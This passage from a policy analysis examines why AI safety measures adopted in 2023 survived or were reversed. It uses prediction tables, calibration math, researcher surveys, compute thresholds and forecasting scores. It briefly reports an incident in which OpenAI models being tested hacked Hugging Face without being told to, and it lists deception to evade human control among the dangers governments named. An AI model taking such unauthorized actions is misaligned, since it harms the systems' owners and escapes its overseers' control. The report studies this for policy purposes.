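One way to compare the explanations is to turn each into a crude rule and apply it to the same cases. The rules say that a policy's main duty or power will no longer be in use by December 2026 if:

- officials adopted or added it during the surprise window (surprise)
- a different party has since taken over (party)
- nobody needs a legislature to cancel it (legal form)
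- it forces companies to do something (industry pressure)

| Policy | Surprise | Party | Legal form | Industry pressure | In use in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Biden's order | No | No | No | No | No |
| US institute's testing | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| UK institute's testing | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
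| China's interim measures | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Chip controls of October 2022 | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, loosened |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| EU high-risk rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, postponed |
| Correct predictions | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | |

Rivalry with China is not in the table because it makes no clear prediction for European or Chinese policy.

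Tossing a coin would get about four of the eight cases right, so none of these explanations is much use alone. Surprise is the worst predictor, and even among the five policies from 2023 it correctly predicts only what happened to Biden's order. But eight cases are too few to rank the explanations, and the chip rules and the high-risk rules are in the table because they looked like good counterexamples. The table also can't rule out that surprise makes reversal somewhat more likely.

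Motive and means together fit the cases better than surprise does. A policy ends when the people in charge want to be rid of it and can easily remove it. Trump wanted to end both Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule, and could easily do so. Chinese regulators could easily have removed their rules but had no motive to. Companies wanted to weaken the EU's AI Act, but changing it required three institutions to agree, so they got only a delay to part of it.

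A motive is easy to find once you know what happened, so this explanation is useful only if people could have seen the motive beforehand. In several cases they could. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order. Nvidia publicly attacked the Diffusion Rule on the day it came out. Labour campaigned on binding rules for the most powerful models, so it was unlikely to close the body that tested them. By summer 2025, the missing standards and the companies' open letter made a delay to the high-risk rules fairly likely.

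The American institute's fate was much harder to predict. It narrowly escaped major cuts in early 2025, and a careful forecaster could have expected it to close. Nobody could have predicted the 2026 policy shift from politicians' stated intentions, because it depended on what a new model could do.

### Which design choices help

A statute is the best protection for a policy when a new government has a motive to remove it. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that only Congress can make American AI policy stable while the president is open to "policy by phone call". They also warn that without an orderly process, officials will improvise a response to the next serious AI-based cyberattack, and that this response is likely to be too harsh. But bills can fail, as those in Ottawa, London and Washington did.

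An institution's budget seems to affect what it can do more than whether it survives. The American institute has survived on far less money than the British one. But a government may give a larger budget because it already values the work, so the comparison can't show how much the money itself helps.

**A recurring duty** also helps, as it did with the summit pledges, provided that a hostile government can't stop the work on its own.

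**Short deadlines** also helped, which is awkward for the fragility argument. Under Biden's order, haste protected whatever officials could finish before the revocation.

To counter hasty lawmaking, Romano wants laws passed in a financial crisis to expire after five or six years, as The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) explains. Congress would set the criteria for judging the laws in advance, and a panel of independent experts would assess them when they expired. She also wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale.

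The cases can't test the idea of fixed expiry dates, because none of the ten measures had one. Coffee's work suggests a serious objection. When a law expires, its supporters have to win again, probably when the public is paying less attention and the industry is as well organized as ever. Five years is also a long time in AI. A law passed when ChatGPT came out would have had its first review in late 2027, well after Mythos.

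The start date of the EU's high-risk rules worked a little like an expiry date, because it forced lawmakers to decide whether the rules were ready, and they chose to postpone them. For AI, an early review that leaves a rule in force unless legislators vote to change it would be safer than an expiry date. If Congress deadlocked, an imperfect rule would stay in place, whereas under Romano's plan it could lapse without anyone having voted against it.

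## What the reversals say about how well people judged the risk

A government's decision to cancel a safety policy doesn't directly show how well people judged the danger. People made at least three separate judgments in 2023, and someone could do well at one and badly at the others. They judged how dangerous advanced AI would become, they chose numbers such as compute thresholds to decide which models a rule should cover, and a few of them forecast how long the policies would last. A cancellation therefore doesn't directly support either the critics' conclusion that the policy's makers panicked or the supporters' conclusion that the new government is reckless.

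*Calibration* is how closely the probabilities people assign to events match how often those events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. We can't tell from a single event, such as the revocation of Biden's order, whether anyone was well calibrated.

### How a calibrated belief moves

A calibrated belief can change a lot, but nobody can predict the direction. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will soon be able to break into well-defended networks, and expects to put the chance at 30% by next year. Then the official already has reason to think 20% is too low and should move to 30% today. The average of the beliefs you might hold tomorrow equals the belief you hold now, or E[p₁] = p₀.

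The idea that alarm about AI naturally fades is hard to reconcile with officials having judged the risk well in 2023. If anyone could tell then that officials would be calmer by 2025 whatever happened in between, those officials were already too alarmed.

The size of the changes matters too. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that when someone updates correctly, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief, and the uncertainty in a belief p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.

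Take the official at 20% again, who is waiting for a test report on a new model.

| Test report | Chance | New belief | Squared change | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 25% | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Reassuring | 75% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 20% | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The official's uncertainty starts at 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and falls to 0.13 on average. This fall of 0.03 equals the average squared change. People who swing between alarm and calm without getting closer to an answer change their estimates by more than this, and people who ignore good evidence change theirs by less.

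American policy since 2022 seems to have moved too much. As an illustration, one person might have put the probability of a severe danger at 10% before ChatGPT, 50% in 2023, 15% in 2025 and 50% again after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026. The squared changes add up to 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.405. For someone who starts at 10% and updates correctly, the expected total is at most 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so this person's total is four and a half times that limit. Still, up to 22% of people who update correctly could have a total at least this large by chance (0.09 ÷ 0.405), so one such history doesn't prove bad judgment.

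Biden's officials and Trump's were different people who started from different beliefs, so the reversals don't show how any one person's view of the risk changed. An election can change who decides policy without changing anyone's mind. Properly testing how well people judged the risk would require many people's probabilities for the same questions over several years, which governments don't publish.

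*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) combined a controlled experiment with data from betting and financial markets, and found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. ChatGPT's release was weak evidence about what AI could do, at least for people who followed the field, because the model behind it had existed for most of a year. If officials behave like gamblers and investors, they may have made too much of the release and too little of the test results that came later. But to an official who had never seen a language model, ChatGPT was strong evidence, and a large change of mind was reasonable.

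### Why a cancelled policy is weak evidence

Suppose we think it equally likely that a policy was an overreaction and that it was a sound response. Say that an overreaction has an 80% chance of reversal, and that a sound policy has a 70% chance if a hostile government takes over. These figures are only illustrative. Once the reversal happens, the probability that the policy was an overreaction is

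(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 ≈ 53%.

So the reversal raises the probability by about three percentage points. If the policy had survived, the probability would have dropped to 40% (0.10 ÷ 0.25), so with these figures a survival is more informative than a reversal.

Evidence is strong only if it is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. To go from 50% to 90% confidence that a policy was an overreaction, we would need an event nine times as likely after an overreaction as after a sound policy. If the ratio for a reversal is 8 to 7, it would take 17 independent reversals. The audit found one outright cancellation among its ten measures.

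Someone who thinks governments rarely cancel sound policies might put the chance of a sound policy being cancelled at 20% instead of 70%, which gives a result of 80%. The disagreement is about how new governments behave, which we can check. Trump revoked up to 42% of Biden's executive orders on his first day, most of them unrelated to AI. Using 42% gives a result of 66%. The AI order's chance of being cancelled was probably higher than that, whether or not it was sound, because Trump had promised to cancel it.

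The official explanation for the revocation also had little to do with danger. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration objected to "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. A person could share Biden's view of the danger and still think his reporting duty was too burdensome.

### What AI researchers believed

Surveys measure belief more directly than policies do. The research group AI Impacts asked about 700 AI researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023 nearly the same questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that October. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the answers.

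| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of the same | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% |
| The same, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
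| Chance that this happens because people can't control AI, median | 10% | 10% |
| Share who gave at least 10% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 48% | 38% |

Researchers changed their minds about when powerful AI would arrive but hardly at all about how dangerous it would be. Their estimated date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction stayed the same, and the share who took an extremely bad outcome seriously fell.

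Officials who felt in 2023 that they had less time than they had thought therefore shared that view with experts. Those who believed that ChatGPT had made the experts more frightened were wrong. But a danger that may come sooner is a good reason to make policy sooner, even if the danger is no more likely than before.

The exact dates deserve little trust. The researchers' forecasts for when AI could do every task and when it could do every occupation were about 70 years apart, though the two are nearly the same thing. Their answers also depended on the question format. Half the respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and their answers averaged 17 years ahead. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, which implied 34 years. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift, but the shift seems real, since even 34 years is less than the combined figure from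 2022.

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, and most of them had not taken part in 2022, so we can't apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to individuals over time. The 13-year shift does not by itself show poor calibration, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers new information. If the date kept moving earlier in every survey, that would suggest poor calibration, because researchers could then predict the next revision. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

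In 2023, about 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38% said faster progress would. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Concern has probably grown, but the surveys asked different people different questions, so we can't tell by how much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on a 2025 panel thought AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040.

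Estimates of the risk can depend more on who is asked than on when. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, when asked almost the same extinction question, gave an average answer of 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on whether AI might destroy humanity, so it was not a representative sample of any wider group.

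Epoch AI scored predictions about AI progress in 2025 from a group of respondents, most of whom worried about AI. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The group's median forecast for tests of AI research skills was mostly accurate. This is some evidence that they understood the technology, but it doesn't show whether they are right about catastrophe.

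### Did the dangers of 2023 arrive?

Three years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about who judged the risk correctly. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 10% chance of a catastrophe within 20 years, with the risk spread evenly. By that estimate, the chance of getting through the first three years safely was 0.9^(3/20), or 98.4%. A skeptic who thought there was no risk would have put it at 100%. If we considered the two views equally likely in 2023, the skeptic's would now have a 50.4% chance of being right, and the other 49.6%.

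The abilities that could lead to a catastrophe are easier to check. Biden's order named helping to develop biological weapons, hacking, influencing events, self-replicating and evading human control through deception.

AI models can now hack computer systems. The British institute's tests showed this ability growing quickly through 2024 and 2025, and a few months later Mythos alarmed the administration that had cancelled Biden's order.

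Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models, suffered a security breach in July 2026. A few days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*. OpenAI had been testing the models at the time, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

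The incident combined two of the dangers that governments had named, hacking and acting outside human control. It also fits a 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which 82% of researchers thought it likely that by 2043 some leading systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of 11 traits to which the typical respondent gave less than an even chance.

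The breach shows that the governments of 2023 were worried about the right kind of risk, and it happened sooner than most of the researchers' dates suggested. But a breach at one company is much less serious than the "catastrophic" harm described in the Bletchley Declaration. It also can't show that anyone's probabilities were right, because the governments didn't give any.

Public evidence on biological weapons is much more limited, partly because the American center has reportedly stopped publishing what it learns about leading models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials were right to put that danger first.

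### Too much, too little, or the wrong target?

Trump's officials had a reasonable argument in January 2025 that Biden had overreacted, because he had imposed duties on companies over harms that nobody had yet seen. The rush began because the public discovered a model that already existed, not because experts had raised their estimates of the danger. That April, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, made a more general argument against alarm. It compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species, and it rejected both utopian and dystopian visions.

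The events of 2026 make it hard to argue that the concern about hacking was an overreaction. The administration that had called Biden's requirements burdensome was asking developers for early access to their models because of a risk that Biden's order had listed. A precaution can also be sensible when the danger is unlikely. Someone who correctly sees a 5% chance of disaster and adopts an easy safeguard will seem to have overreacted 95% of the time. The order mainly required developers to send the government reports, so its critics need to show that the reporting was burdensome as well as that the danger was small.

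**Underreaction.** Others think the governments of 2023 did far too little. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher at Anthropic, warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Several AI pioneers backed the warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). People who share this view can point out that no government ordered the pause that the March 2023 open letter called for, and that Congress still doesn't require anyone to test a frontier model.

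Researchers at leading companies see models before the public does, so their warnings matter. But "meaningful risk" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, and nobody can score a forecast that vague. People who want governments to act on such warnings would make a stronger case by giving a probability and a date.

Another complaint is that the 2023 debate was about the wrong things. Schneier on Security (2023), the blog of security expert Bruce Schneier, described that October's debate as a "cacophony of coded language, contradictory views, and provocative policy demands". It said some factions had business motives and others were thinking of national security. It warned that lawmakers who missed these motives could also miss the real consequences of the rules they were writing.

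The AI Impacts survey lends this some support. In it, 86% of researchers said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of 11 possible problems. Manipulation of public opinion came next at 79%, and the share for economic inequality was 71%. Biden's officials addressed such problems with work on marking AI-made content and on discrimination. Trump's officials dropped much of that work, while testing for weapons and hacking continued.

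Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a fuller version of this complaint in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that AI will transform society and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics wrongly assume that whatever the technology can do will happen, so the critics concentrate on slowing it down. Kapoor and his coauthors are equally impatient with people who treat today's institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

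They also doubt that AI is about to take over AI research. AI does well on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but when they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

They want policy to include a broad set of defenses, and making models behave as intended is only one of them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, "the most neglected component today". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what any rule for a handful of developers can achieve.

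By that standard the measures of 2023 were lopsided, because almost all of the ten were aimed at developers or at testing what they make. The screening of DNA orders, a small part of Biden's executive order, is closer to what Kapoor and colleagues want, since it works no matter which model a criminal has used.

The break-in at Hugging Face supports both rules for developers and work on resilience. Better controls at OpenAI would have kept the models inside their test, but the UN's scientific panel put neglect of basic cybersecurity, a failure of resilience, first among the causes.

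### The compute thresholds

The thresholds written into the rules became badly outdated. Biden's order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set its at 10^25. A rough estimate of how outdated they became can use the example in Anthropic's safety policy, in which computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a year, although real rates vary.

If efficiency triples every year, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A model that would have taken 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026, which is well below the American threshold and also below the European one.

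Meanwhile, the largest training runs would have grown by the same factor of 27. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger should therefore have fallen to 3.7 × 10^24, while one meant to catch only the leading models should have risen to 2.7 × 10^27. These differ by a factor of about 730, so no single threshold could serve both purposes for long.

This was partly foreseeable, and Biden and the EU's lawmakers both let officials change the figure later. California was less careful when it adopted 10^26 operations in September 2025, almost two years after Biden. By then, on the same assumptions, a model trained with just under that much computation could be as capable as one trained with about eight times as much in 2023.

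With a compute threshold, unlike a test of ability, a developer knows before training starts whether the duty will apply, so the threshold is a decent trigger for an early report. But it was never a good measure of how dangerous a model is, and it gets worse the longer the number stays unchanged.

### Who saw the revocation coming?

Forecasts of what would happen to Biden's order are the easiest of the three judgments to score. One common method counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast probability. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

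On 19 January 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on whether anyone would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028. The question page, *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), shows a group forecast of 88.5% from 31 people.

| Basis for the forecast | Chance of revocation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| How often presidents revoke such orders | 15% | 0.72 |
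| A coin toss | 50% | 0.25 |
| Metaculus (counts amendments too) | 88.5% | 0.01 |

History was a poor guide here because it didn't account for Trump's promise to cancel the order. He made that promise on 2 December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, according to the quotations collected in Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?*. From then on, the order's future depended mostly on the election. A forecaster in early 2024 who gave Trump an even chance of winning, a 90% chance of keeping his promise if he won, and a Democratic winner a 5% chance of revoking the order would have put the overall chance of revocation at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 47.5%.

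That would have been a good forecast, but its squared error is 0.28, slightly worse than a coin toss would score, so we can't tell skill from luck by one outcome. If the Metaculus users were already near 88.5% before the election, they were probably overconfident and lucky, though they could also count on amendments and a window of almost five years. A forecast of 88.5% made after the election was about right.

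By then nearly everyone expected the revocation. Three days after the vote, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote that a repeal on the first day was likely. From 9 November, people could bet on Kalshi on whether Trump would repeal or change the order within his first hundred days (Kalshi's *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024)). On 14 November, the law firm Mintz's *AI Under a Second Trump Administration* (2024) predicted a rollback. The forecasters were right, but they only had to believe a promise that Trump had made in public and his party had put in its platform.

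Biden's officials may have made the best use of the same forecast. Stanford's researchers suspected that they set short deadlines to finish before a new president could stop them. If so, they judged the risk to the policy well.

It was harder to forecast whether a policy's function would survive than whether the document would. On 1 November 2025, forecasters gave a 15% chance that companies would still have to report large training runs to the federal government at the end of that year (Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025)). Trump had revoked that requirement more than nine months earlier, and a replacement would have had to appear within two months, so 15% was too high. Metaculus users have also given a 25% chance that the United States will make safety checks on AI models compulsory before 20 January 2029. The framework of June 2026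 doesn't count because it is voluntary, and Congress has a little over two years left to make the checks compulsory.
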